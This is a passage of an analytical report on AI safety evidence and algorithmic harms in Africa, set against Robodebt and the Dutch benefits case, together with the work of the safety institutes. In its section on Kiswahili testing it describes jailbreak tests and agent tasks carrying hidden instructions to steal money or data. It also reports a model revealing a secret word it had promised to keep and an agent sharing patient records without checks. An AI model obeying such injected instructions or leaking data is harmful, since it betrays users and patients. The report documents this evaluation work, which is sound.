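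Uganda could instead accept other proof of age, such as a voter card, medical records or the word of neighbours, and register people at home. This would let through some false claims, which the government could weigh against the harm of refusing tens of thousands of people who qualify.

Kenya's courts have been firmer about identity schemes. In October 2021 the High Court stopped the rollout of the new Huduma card because the government had not first assessed the risks to people's data. Such an assessment is closer to the kind of safety check Orembo wants, although the judge based the ruling on a data protection law and did not mention AI safety.

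### Credit scores in Kenya

Credit scoring is the hardest of Orembo's examples to document. Lenders keep their formulas secret, and a trader who cannot get a loan rarely learns why. The best-documented harm from Kenya's lending apps comes from how some lenders behave after making a loan. In 2023, for instance, Kenya's data protection commissioner fined Mulla Pride, the company behind the apps KeCredit and Faircash, nearly KSh3 million. The company had used contact details from borrowers' phones to send threatening messages, which even a perfectly fair credit score would not have prevented.

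A study of the loan service M-Shwari provides some evidence of what rejected applicants lose. M-Shwari, which the phone company Safaricom and a Kenyan bank launched in 2012, scores customers partly on their use of phones and mobile money. The economists Tavneet Suri, Prashant Bharadwaj and William Jack compared customers who scored just above the cut-off for a loan with otherwise similar customers just below it. Those who qualified were 6.3 percentage points less likely to give up necessary spending after a setback.

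This result supports both sides. M-Shwari lent to many people a bank would have ignored, so their alternative to an automated score was often no formal credit. The result also means that people excluded by the score lose something. The study does not show that the score excluded anyone unfairly, or that informal workers did worse than people with payslips. Orembo's claim about credit is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence on insurance or identity cards.

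### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal

Rich countries with strong institutions have made very similar mistakes. From 2016, Australia's welfare agency used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to look for people it had overpaid. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the tax office's records were annual, so the software often spread a year's income evenly over 26 fortnights.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and correctly claimed benefits while out of work for the other half. The software would average those earnings to A$1,000 for every fortnight and flag the person for hiding income while claiming. The arithmetic was simple and had no bugs. The scheme raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people and put the onus on them to prove that they owed nothing.

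An appeal that corrects one person's debt may leave everyone else's in place. Some people won appeals against debts raised by Australia's Robodebt scheme, and in 2017 a tribunal member ruled that income averaging could not by itself prove a debt. The government did not take the case to a higher tier, where the decision would have been public, and continued the scheme until 2019, when a Federal Court case forced it to concede. It later refunded or cancelled well over A$1 billion of debts, and in 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel".

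In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. From 2013, it used a model trained on past cases to flag risky applications for officials to check, and one factor in the model was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials then demanded that parents repay the whole benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over a small mistake such as a missing signature. The country's highest administrative court upheld this harsh reading of the law until 2019. After a parliamentary inquiry, the government resigned in January 2021 and promised affected parents at least €30,000 each.

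These scandals count against the idea that strong courts and a free press prevent such harm. Orembo says she does not assume perfect institutions in the global North, so her claim is comparative. Even the comparative claim needs qualifying, because Kenya's High Court condemned the insurance launch after 17 months, while Robodebt ran for about three years before the government gave in. The clearest difference is in redress. Australian and Dutch victims eventually received large sums, Kenyans have received a court-ordered plan, and Uganda's pensioners won a finding of fault but no remedy.

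Poverty also makes the same error more dangerous. A false debt can ruin an Australian's life, and people have linked several suicides to Robodebt, but Australians with a broken leg do not have to pay a year's insurance premium before surgery. The problem is not unique to Africa, but victims there may have less to fall back on and less chance of getting their money back.

### The objection that these are failures of government

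Someone who works on frontier AI could accept all this evidence and still say that it has nothing to do with AI safety. They could argue that governments made bad rules, ignored warnings and treated poor people harshly, as they also did when they used paper forms, and that the proper remedies are administrative law and better politicians.

The objection that the harm comes from the institution is mostly right for Uganda. Even if the fingerprint scanners worked perfectly, people who had never registered would still have no card. If the government accepted a voter card instead, many of them could get the grant without any change to the software. Robodebt is similar, because the software correctly applied an unlawful rule.

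In Kenya, by contrast, a perfect predictor of income would have removed the overcharging even if no official had behaved any better. The formula's errors, like Google Translate's errors in Tigrinya, are measurable flaws in a model and its data. The government made them worse by deciding who would bear them and relying on appeals that do not seem to work well. The Dutch case also combined a discriminatory model with a harsh repayment rule, and either could have hurt people without the other.

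Software also changes what a bad government can do. Using officials alone, no ministry could have estimated the incomes of millions of households within months. A published formula can also look objective even when nobody can understand it. Brian Lishenga, who chairs an association of Kenyan private hospitals, said the formula in the official gazette "could as well have been written in ancient Egyptian". He now calls the means test a great tool for helping the government avoid responsibility.

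None of this requires advanced AI, which is a difficulty for Orembo's argument. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, software built for a single task can do measurable good if the task is clear, suitable data exist and an institution can introduce it carefully. Kenya's means test fell short on both data and deployment. That failure is a good reason to inspect government algorithms, but the inspectors need not be the same people who check whether a frontier model can help build a weapon.

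### Clinics in Kenya and Rwanda

AI has also worked well in African institutions. The Scientific Panel's account of health is based partly on research in Kenya and Rwanda, where general-purpose models supported health workers or answered their questions.

The Kenyan work took place at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, where Robert Korom and colleagues from Penda and OpenAI studied a tool called AI Consult in 2025. The tool ran on an OpenAI model and checked the clinician's notes at several points during a visit, but the clinician always made the decision. It showed green when it found no problems, yellow for advice the clinician could choose to read, and red for a possible serious error, which the clinician had to look at before continuing.

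The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without the tool, and independent doctors then reviewed the records of a sample of visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Later, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool and 4.3% in the group without it said they did not feel better, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study is good evidence that the tool reduces errors, but it does not yet show that patients are healthier as a result. OpenAI also had an interest in a good result.

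Local conditions helped a lot. Penda already kept electronic records in English and had designed the tool around the way its clinicians work. Many clinicians ignored the red warnings at first, but the benefits grew after managers trained staff, arranged peer coaching and tracked how often clinicians left a serious warning unresolved. The model stayed the same, so the improvement came from the institution.

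In Rwanda, Samuel Rutunda and colleagues collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in four districts. They had five AI models and local clinicians answer a sample, and experts rated the answers on 11 measures, including accuracy and the risk of harm. The models scored higher than the clinicians. They did only slightly worse in Kinyarwanda than in English, which is encouraging because models often do badly in Kinyarwanda on other tests. But the researchers did not observe care, so the results provide little evidence of what a health worker would do with the advice in a village.

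The alternative matters here too, because a Rwandan health worker with an urgent question may have no doctor to ask, and an imperfect answer can be better than none. The worker can also reject an answer that seems strange, which Nduta could not do with her premium.

### What a test before release could have caught

| Case | What a test of the software could have found | What it would have missed |
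|---|---|---|
| Kenya's health insurance | Overestimated incomes among the poorest | Demands for a year's payment up front; unexplained refusals of appeals |
| Uganda's identity card | Scanners that cannot read worn fingerprints | A law that made the card compulsory; the cost of reaching an office |
| Kenya's lending apps | Lower scores for particular groups | Threats to borrowers and their contacts |
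| Robodebt | False debts for people with uneven earnings | A government that carried on after losing appeals |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Higher risk scores for non-citizens | Repayment of the whole benefit over small mistakes |
| Kenya's clinics | Wrong or dangerous medical advice | Clinicians who ignored the warnings |

These tests would have to be run on each system with data about the people it would affect. The usual frontier tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons or deception would have caught none of the failures in the middle column. Only the clinics used a general-purpose model of the kind that safety institutes examine, and even there the main question was whether its medical advice was sound.

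Credit scores are especially hard to test in advance. A lender knows whether the people it accepted repaid their loans, but not whether the people it rejected would have. To find out, it would have to lend to some applicants with low scores and accept the losses.

In Kenya, IDinsight tested the software and reported its main fault days before the launch, but as an adviser it had no power to delay the release. A court with the power to intervene ruled a year and a half later, when 18.7 million people had already enrolled and the judge thought it was too late to switch the system off.

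## What AI safety institutes test and which countries take part

Orembo describes the safety institutes' work fairly accurately. The American and British institutes concentrate on dangerous abilities such as hacking, and they see unreleased models only because companies agree to show them. She is less accurate about the institutes' international network. Joining the network does not guarantee access to unreleased models, and Kenyan testers had already twice helped it test AI in Kiswahili before she published her essay.

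### What the American and British institutes look for

In June 2025 the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The testing focuses mainly on national security, and the agreements allow it to take place in classified settings. They also help the government follow international competition in AI, which is not a safety purpose.

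Companies often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. A normal chatbot may refuse to help with a cyberattack, but the refusal doesn't show whether it could help someone who got around its safeguards. Testers can learn more about what the model can do from a version that rarely refuses, but companies have good reason not to share such versions widely. For deployment risks, the ordinary version is usually the right one to test, because it is the one a clinic or ministry will use.

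Britain's AI Security Institute tests the most advanced models for their capabilities and risk of misuse, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). When the British government renamed the institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Orembo lists discrimination first among her deployment risks, so the gap she describes is partly deliberate in Britain's case.

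The British institute does study some effects on society, as well as risks such as biological weapons. In 2025 its researchers and their colleagues published an experiment in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 AI models, to find out what makes a chatbot persuasive. The experiment does not show whether the same models would persuade people in Kenya, and it did not examine the use of AI in places such as a benefits office in Nairobi.

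The institute also provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*. The 2026 edition concentrates on emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose models, though it also covers unreliable answers, jobs and human autonomy. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) points out that the edition describes AI progress as "jagged" and model performance as especially uneven in languages other than English. The safety report reviews other people's research and does not commit anyone to running a test.

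### Access that companies and governments can withdraw

Orembo says that the institutes depend on voluntary arrangements with AI companies. Later events support this. CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and it has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In August 2026 the White House completed a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, which is also voluntary, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.

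The White House had still not published its framework for testing AI models in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A regulator in Lusaka who hears that a model has passed therefore cannot find out what the test covered, which makes it hard to rely on the results from abroad.

At the end of September, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the companies would strengthen their internal controls, hire independent auditors to check them and set up board committees to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law later.

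Britain's access to new AI models depended on the US government as well as the companies. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the British institute until American officials had reviewed them. A senior US official said the reason was that "they're American companies". By 11 October the administration had reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report carried by The Straits Times.

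The dispute lasted less than three weeks, and Britain is a close American ally with one of the world's best-known institutes. An African institute would have less to offer the companies and less influence in Washington, so its access would probably be at least as fragile.

The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026, its AI Act has given the European Commission legal authority to evaluate general-purpose models and fine companies that break the rules. Companies that want European customers therefore have a reason to cooperate even if they would rather not.

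### Whether countries choose to stay outside the network

The institutes founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a sharper focus on the science of testing. The network's American and British members have also dropped "safety" from their names.

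The UK AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member, and none are from Latin America or South Asia. Orembo is right that few countries in the Global South take part.

She also writes that countries outside the network "deny themselves access" to shaping the safety agenda and miss the chance to test foreign AI systems. This wording suggests that they could join if they wanted to, but she names no country that turned down a place. The US government announced the original ten members in September 2024, and the list is the same today. India announced its own safety institute in January 2025 but is still not a member, which could be India's decision or the network's. In Geneva, Pakistan's delegate described a situation in which most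 of the world has no voice, which suggests that Pakistan has not chosen to stay out.

The claim about testing foreign systems is weaker. Anyone can download an open model and test it. Closed models are harder to test, but researchers can usually pay to use them once they are on sale. AfriGuard and HealMed report tests done this way by researchers outside any network of governments. An African university could do the same if it had the money and the fluent speakers.

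Non-members lack access to models before release, but membership in the network doesn't guarantee it either. The British institute was coordinating the network when the White House asked companies to keep new models from the institute. Membership also doesn't give access to software inside a ministry or bank. Kenya has belonged to the network since it began, but this did not help Kenyans find out how the Social Health Authority's formula worked.

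Members have a say in how the network tests AI, and they use it for different ends. NIST (2026) says that CAISI will "advocate for U.S. interests" there. Countries outside the network have no comparable way to argue for their own interests.

### What the network found in Kiswahili

Kiswahili (Swahili) was one of ten languages in a joint test that Singapore's institute led and first reported in June 2025. The institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, according to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). They translated about 700 English prompts into most of the other languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means trying to talk a model out of its safety rules. Singapore ran the tests, and Kenya's team judged the Kiswahili replies.

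Across all the languages, human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. Results were worst for jailbreaking, where only about half of at least one model's replies in Kiswahili, Japanese and Korean were acceptable. Japanese and Korean have plenty of text online, so a shortage of training text cannot fully explain these results.

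The Kenyan reviewers noticed faults that a percentage would not show. A model sometimes said that it would not reveal a secret word and then revealed it. Some replies to Kiswahili questions were entirely in English. The AI model used as an automatic judge also made mistakes, such as failing to recognise a reply that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as a refusal.

The institutes then tested AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results on fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless requests, but a file contained a hidden instruction to steal money or data, or a careless agent might send private information to the wrong person. To pass, an agent had to refuse the malicious tasks and complete the harmless ones safely.

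| Type of task in Kiswahili | Larger closed model: passed | Smaller open model: passed |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious request | 33% | 13% |
| Harmless request with a hidden malicious instruction | 79% | 32% |
| Harmless request that is easy to handle unsafely | 72% | 28% |
| All tasks | 51% | 20% |

The two models together passed 35% of the tasks in Kiswahili, compared with about 40% in English according to a summary by the UK AI Security Institute. This gap of about 5 percentage points was much smaller than the 31-point gap between the models in Kiswahili. A Kenyan agency using one of these agents would have gained far more by choosing the better model than by switching to English.

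These pass rates make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or being unable to use a tool. But some failures were serious. The larger model agreed to share patient records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them or whether the patients had consented. The tools were simulated, so no records leaked, but a hospital could easily face the same problem.

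The automatic judges disagreed with the Kenyan reviewers on about 40% of the tasks, and more often over leaks of sensitive information than over fraud.

Orembo's claim that frontier safety tests "seldom" include the relevant languages and contexts remains fair, although these tests are good evidence that the institutes do not ignore African languages altogether. Kiswahili was the only African language in either test. The organisers chose languages partly according to which institutes had fluent speakers, so Kiswahili was probably included because Kenya took part. If so, Hausa and Amharic are unlikely to be tested until someone who speaks them takes part. This supports Orembo's argument about participation more than her point about access.

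The contexts were mostly foreign too. Kenya wrote ten of the 158 agent tasks, on fraud such as phishing and impersonation, and the organisers adapted the rest from existing test sets. In the earlier test, even Canada's reviewers found prompts that did not fit, such as one about breaching the copyright on T.S. Eliot's poetry, which was already out of copyright in Canada. Neither test covered discrimination or whether anyone could appeal against a decision.

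The institutes also withheld information that African buyers could have used. In the first test, the two models' results in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories, but Vij and colleagues do not say which model was which. They explain that their main aim was to develop a common testing method. That is reasonable for a scientific exercise, but it means a Kenyan hospital cannot tell which model was much less safe.

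The United States is not listed as a participant in either exercise, although the cybersecurity part of the agent test used software written by its institute, CAISI. Britain, Australia and the EU ran the cybersecurity tests, and Kenya helped analyse the results. Kenya's team seems to have been the same four people in both exercises.

### What companies promised in New Delhi

*From Safety to Impact* (Bhatt, 2026) traces how the international AI summits moved from existential risks from frontier AI, the focus at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, to adoption and development, the main subjects in New Delhi in February 2026. The American and British institutes were moving towards security over the same period, so Orembo's picture of an agenda increasingly centred on frontier models fits the institutes better than the summits.

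The New Delhi summit produced two commitments from AI companies. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that they are voluntary and that leading frontier companies endorsed them. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* also names four Indian participants: Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket.

Under one commitment, companies will share anonymised, aggregated data on how people use AI, so that governments can study its effects on jobs, skills and productivity. The data might show that many Kenyans ask chatbots about their health, but it would not show whether the answers harmed anyone. It is also unlikely to reveal much about credit scoring, because the people being scored do not use the software themselves.

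The other commitment comes closer to what Orembo wants. Companies will jointly test AI in different languages and cultural settings, and will develop tools and benchmarks for underrepresented languages and regions, according to The Sunday Guardian. If they do this well, their work could cover many more African languages than the network's joint tests have.

Bhatia and colleagues welcomed the promise as a major step but warned that it could become a box-checking exercise. They want independent evaluators to run some of the tests, and companies to publish detailed results and report back to the communities that helped them. Without published results, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has kept its promise or what it found.

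They also explain why translating an English test is not enough. An American set of health questions may barely cover tuberculosis, which is common in India, so a high score on the Hindi translation might not show that a model can answer Indian patients' questions. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project built a test suite called Samiksha with Indian community health workers, who contributed the words patients use and advised on how long answers should be. Samiksha is a good example of the work the commitment describes, although Bhatia and colleagues do not present it as a result of the commitment.

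### Should the institutes specialise?

A defender of the institutes could argue that they are right to neglect exclusion and discrimination. Testing whether a model can help with a biological weapon requires rare expertise, secure facilities and often a version of the model that companies give to very few people. If the institutes don't do this testing, probably no other public body will. But regulators, universities and journalists can study an unfair welfare system. Reporters in Kenya, for example, rebuilt the health insurance formula from survey data without a safety institute's help.

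A British institute also has no authority to inspect a Kenyan welfare program, and most Kenyans would not want it to have any. Judging such a program involves deciding how much a family should pay or what evidence of age is good enough, and those decisions belong to Kenya's courts and politicians.

This is a good defence of the institutes' focus on dangerous abilities, but it does not address which languages they should test in. A request for dangerous help may get a different answer in Yoruba than in English, so even an institute concerned only with weapons and cyberattacks would need to test in Yoruba. AI companies have recognised this, and in July 2026 their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, published a brief on testing for severe risks in several languages.

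The defence also works only if other bodies handle the remaining harms. Britain has a data protection regulator, a financial regulator and an equality commission, so its AI Security Institute can leave bias to them. Countries that rely on British test results may not have equally strong bodies. Orembo says they have fewer resources, which is very likely true, though she gives no budgets. Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its institute in 2023, and few African regulators could expect a similar sum for testing AI.

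African regulators have one advantage in gaining access to companies. Britain's institute has to ask companies for their models, while Kenya's data protection commissioner can legally demand information and investigate organisations that handle personal data. Foreign companies can sometimes be taken to court too. In 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that Meta, which owns Facebook, could be sued there over the dismissal of content moderators.

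A regulator that can demand documents still needs statisticians to tell whether a formula overcharges the poor, and it may be reluctant to confront another part of the same government. Even after Kenya's Ombudsman intervened, the Social Health Authority withheld the weights that an inspector would need to recalculate anyone's premium.

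## Who could produce safety evidence in Africa

Orembo proposes a regional safety institute to fill the gap in evidence, working through the 55-member African Union (AU). It could save a lot of effort in testing models in African languages, but it could do little if a ministry refused to hand over its records. The institute does not exist yet, and most of the African and UN projects that might do part of its work are small or still being planned.

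### The case for one shared institute

Orembo argues that African countries differ so much in institutions, infrastructure and regulation that it is not feasible for all 54 to have their own sophisticated testing bodies. A shared institute could pool scarce experts and build on the African Union's Data Policy Framework and Continental AI Strategy. She does not say what it would cost, how many people it would employ or whether it could demand anything from companies.

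Sharing saves the most effort where countries would otherwise repeat each other's work. Nigeria and Niger both have millions of Hausa speakers, so one set of Hausa test questions could serve both. Sharing helps much less with checking how a pension office treats people without an identity card, because each country has its own rules and records.

Orembo also wants international benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, to include African languages and settings. She wants civil society groups to supply evidence because they work directly with communities and often see harm long before it appears in official reports.

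These groups are good at finding problems, but they usually can't tell how common those problems are. A legal aid office might meet 40 people who lost a benefit through an automated decision. Forty cases out of 500 decisions would be a disaster, but if the agency made 5 million decisions, the office would need to know how many other victims never asked for help. To find out, someone has to draw a random sample from the agency's files, which usually requires the agency's consent or the legal power to access them.

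### Two other plans

Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, had already proposed an African institute a year earlier. Two of the paper's 25 writers are Scott Timcke of Research ICT Africa, Orembo's organisation, and Tegawendé Bissyandé, who now sits on the Scientific Panel. Their plan has five pillars:

1. AI policy that protects the human rights of the most vulnerable people
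2. an African AI Safety Institute
3. public education about AI
4. an early warning system, with benchmarks for at least 25 African languages
5. a yearly AU forum on AI safety and security

The benchmarks in the fourth pillar have a narrower purpose than Orembo's. Segun and colleagues want them to measure how well the warning system detects deepfakes and organised disinformation in each language. Governments could complete this pillar without learning whether a chatbot gives safe medical advice in Tigrinya.

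The two proposed institutes also differ in emphasis. Orembo worries mainly about imported models, while Segun and colleagues want their institute to test locally developed models and to obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier models as well.

The proposed forum is the more original idea. It would run for at least ten years, publish a yearly report on risks and incidents, and negotiate with technology companies on behalf of all 55 AU members. Companies might answer a joint request even if they would ignore one from a single country such as Eswatini.

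Segun and colleagues cite an index whose researchers found evidence of work on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of the 41 African countries they assessed. The researchers collected that evidence between 2021 and 2023, so the number may well be higher now.

In *Priorities for Africa*, a brief for the Stimson Center, an American think tank, Tombe and Kilungu (2026) give priority to national institutions. They want each country to set up an oversight body, with the AU helping to harmonise the rules. Each body would be independent of its government because the government itself may be causing the harm. They accuse Kenya's government of using AI-generated content against the 2024 tax protests, during which it also ordered an internet shutdown.

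This is a problem for Orembo's proposal, because an AU institute would answer to the governments whose systems it might need to criticise. The AU strategy calls for independent national bodies, but Tombe and Kilungu report that these "do not yet exist". Kenya's AI task force and Zambia's AI council, for example, are government bodies with limited mandates. Where money is short, Tombe and Kilungu would accept making an existing institution independent instead of creating a new one.

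### What has begun

| Initiative | Task | Money and staff | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya's regulatory sandbox | Supervised trials of new digital products, including AI | Kenya's communications regulator runs it | Working since 2023 |
| African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security | Research, policy work and training | Canadian and British public money; two host organisations | Working since September 2025 |
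| Kenyan safety initiative | An international declaration, with a focus on children | None reported | Countries were drafting the declaration in September 2026 |
| Eswatini's AI Safety and Standards Centre | Training, standards and eventually testing | Two partner organisations; no budget reported | Launched in October 2026; laboratory only proposed |
| UN capacity-building network | Sharing AI expertise between countries | More than 20 countries had nominated centres by July 2026 | Forming |
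| Global Fund for AI | Skills, data and computing power for developing countries | Target of $3 billion | Proposed |

Orembo calls the sandbox an encouraging first step. According to Datasphere Initiative's *Kenya's ICT Sandbox*, it lets companies test products that may fall outside current rules and offers incentives such as waived requirements. The Communications Authority of Kenya's *CA Regulatory Sandbox* page lists broadcasting, courier services and online commerce among the fields it covers. In its July 2026 call for applicants, the Authority asked for a business model, managers' CVs and an exit strategy, according to Dawan Africa's *CA opens regulatory sandbox for tech innovators*.

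A company enters the sandbox by choice, usually before it starts selling a product. The Authority may learn a lot about a Nairobi start-up's chatbot, but it cannot use the sandbox to examine the health insurance formula or a foreign model that Kenyans already use. *Kenya urged to pilot AI regulatory Sandbox* (Kamau, 2026) reported that participants at an April 2026 meeting in Nairobi urged the government to pilot a separate 90-day sandbox just for AI. Their main aim was to attract investment and make Kenya an AI hub.

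In September, Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) described talks on a declaration with countries including Australia and the United Kingdom. The focus on protecting children is closer to Guterres's first concern in Geneva than to Orembo's. A declaration could lead to joint testing, but Capital FM reported no new organisation, budget or staff.

Eswatini's centre is a partnership between the national standards authority and AICE Africa, which supplies the AI expertise. allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026) reports that the centre will start with the standards authority's own operations, including a new AI platform for managing inspections and certificates, and will train auditors and regulators later. The partners also propose a laboratory that would take account of African languages, data and social conditions, which is very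 close to what Orembo wants.

The partners sensibly say they will offer certification only if they have validated methods, qualified people and accreditation. One of the two international standards they plan to use, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. A hospital could meet this standard by keeping good records and assigning clear responsibilities, and still use a chatbot that gives bad advice in siSwati.

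The African Hub in Cape Town is the closest thing to a working safety institute, though it is a university project with no inspection powers. The University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation, launched it on 28 September 2025, according to the university's *UCT launches African Hub to lead AI safety and governance debates* (2025). Its researchers are meeting community organisations to build a register of AI harms to women and girls, according to the Center's *GCG Annual Report* (2026). This puts Orembo's idea about civil society into practice for at least one kind of harm.

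Its resources are also modest. The Global Center, which runs several other large projects, had a team of 13 in 2025/26. A separate fellowship in Cape Town, meant partly to inform the Hub's research, had money for six people at about $20,500 each, according to Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*. That is about $123,000 in total, while Britain put £100 million into the taskforce behind its own institute.

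### What the UN could pay for

In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set a $3 billion target for the Global Fund for AI, an amount he said was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (UN News). *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* (The Eastleigh Voice) reports that he was still preparing his recommendations in July, and that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for the UN's Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building.

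Neither scheme is mainly about safety. The fund would pay for skills, data and computing power, which safety testers need, but so do companies building farming apps, so governments would have to reserve some of the money for evaluation. Even 1% of the target would be $30 million, enough to greatly expand a field this small.

The money would also be voluntary. Guterres's 2025 report to the General Assembly set out voluntary financing options to help every country reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity" (Digital Watch, *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*). The fund will soon lose its main advocate, because Guterres is stepping down after a decade in office (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*).

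The idea still has political support. At an AI safety summit in Barbados in November 2026, participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies set up shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI models (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). They also called for stronger institutions to deal with AI risks, particularly in the Global South.

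### What testers can do with open models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so testers can study it without the developer's permission. A university in Kampala can ask the model the same 10,000 questions every month without paying for each answer. If patients consent, the university can also use their real questions without sending that data to a foreign company. Other researchers can repeat the test on exactly the same model, whereas a company can change a closed model at any time.

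Testers can also alter an open model. They could train it on examples of dangerous requests in Hausa and measure whether its refusals improve, or remove its safeguards to find out what it could do for someone determined to misuse it. Government institutes often need a company's cooperation to do such work on a closed model.

The main cost is hardware. Qwen2.5 72B, one of the open models that lost a lot of accuracy in Swahili and Zulu, has about 72 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 144 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least two high-end 80-gigabyte chips. Compressing each parameter to half a byte reduces this to 36 gigabytes, which fits on one chip. But compression can change a model's answers, so testers should test the version that the clinic or ministry will use.

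Results for an open model do not apply to a closed one, and the closed models did much better on medical questions in African languages. Researchers who download a model also learn nothing about the office that uses it.

### Which route suits which test

| Need | Regional institute | National bodies | International bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Could bargain for many countries at once | Can demand access in public contracts | Some see unreleased models if companies agree |
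| Language expertise | Could recruit across borders | Strong in their own languages | Depends on which countries take part |
| Computing power | Could share machines | Too expensive for many | Good in rich countries; UN pools only proposed |
| Incident reports | Could compare cases between countries | Closest to patients, courts and claimants | May miss slow or local harms |
| Power to act | None unless governments grant it | Regulators and courts can order changes | None over an African ministry |

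National governments can make access to a system a condition of buying it, which is more direct than joining the international network as Kenya did. A contract could require the supplier to let outside testers try the exact system on local data before launch, and to disclose how it calculates each result. Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* reports that experts at a discussion on safe AI recommended building safety benchmarks into procurement and keeping non-AI alternatives. These conditions work only if the agency buying the system wants to know about its faults.

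A lack of computing power limits some tests. Segun and colleagues say that Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, which makes it hard to run complex automated evaluations of frontier models. Munga writes in *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?* (2026) that only 5% of the continent's AI talent can get the computing power they need. Jonathan Shock, who co-leads the Hub, has announced an African Compute Initiative to share computers between universities.

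For language tests, though, people are likely to cost more than machines. Suppose an institute asks a model 1,000 questions in each of 25 languages, and each answer is 500 tokens long. The 12.5 million tokens would cost $125 at an illustrative price of $10 per million, or $625 if African languages needed five times as many tokens. If three fluent speakers each spent three minutes on every answer, the review would take 3,750 hours in total, or about two years of full-time work. Medical questions would need speakers with medical training, who cost more. An institute with a limited budget should therefore hire reviewers for these tests before it buys many chips.

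Some of this work has started without an AU institute. GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, supported a challenge that collected attacks on AI models in African languages, described in its *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*. The organisers kept only attacks that reliably produced harmful behaviour, such as unsafe medical advice or hate speech.

National governments hold almost all the power to act on a finding. According to EthicsLab, participants in the Cape Town webinar kept asking whether Africa can regulate technology that companies develop elsewhere, and Samuel Segun replied that AI regulation should not be separate from wider rules on data. This is practical advice because 36 African countries had data protection laws by 2024, while few have laws specifically about AI. Kenya was still consulting the public on its AI policy in March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial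 Intelligence and Emerging Technologies Policy*, and Munga reports that Nigeria is developing an AI law.

A regional institute is best suited to running shared language tests and comparing incidents, while national bodies are better able to investigate a particular welfare office or lender. Studying the dangers of frontier models requires international bodies, because a regional institute would struggle to get access to unreleased models. The three could work together. For example, a regional team could write and grade a test of medical questions in Hausa, and Nigeria's health ministry could refuse to buy a chatbot that failed the test.

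### Objections to the regional plan

The AU has often found it easier to adopt a plan than to carry it out. It adopted a convention on cybersecurity and data protection in 2014, but the convention did not get the 15 ratifications it needed to take effect until 2023. Segun and colleagues acknowledge that the success of the AU's AI strategy depends on whether member states are willing and able to turn it into policy and enforceable rules. Munga says the $60 billion Africa AI Fund set out in the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence is "yet to take off".

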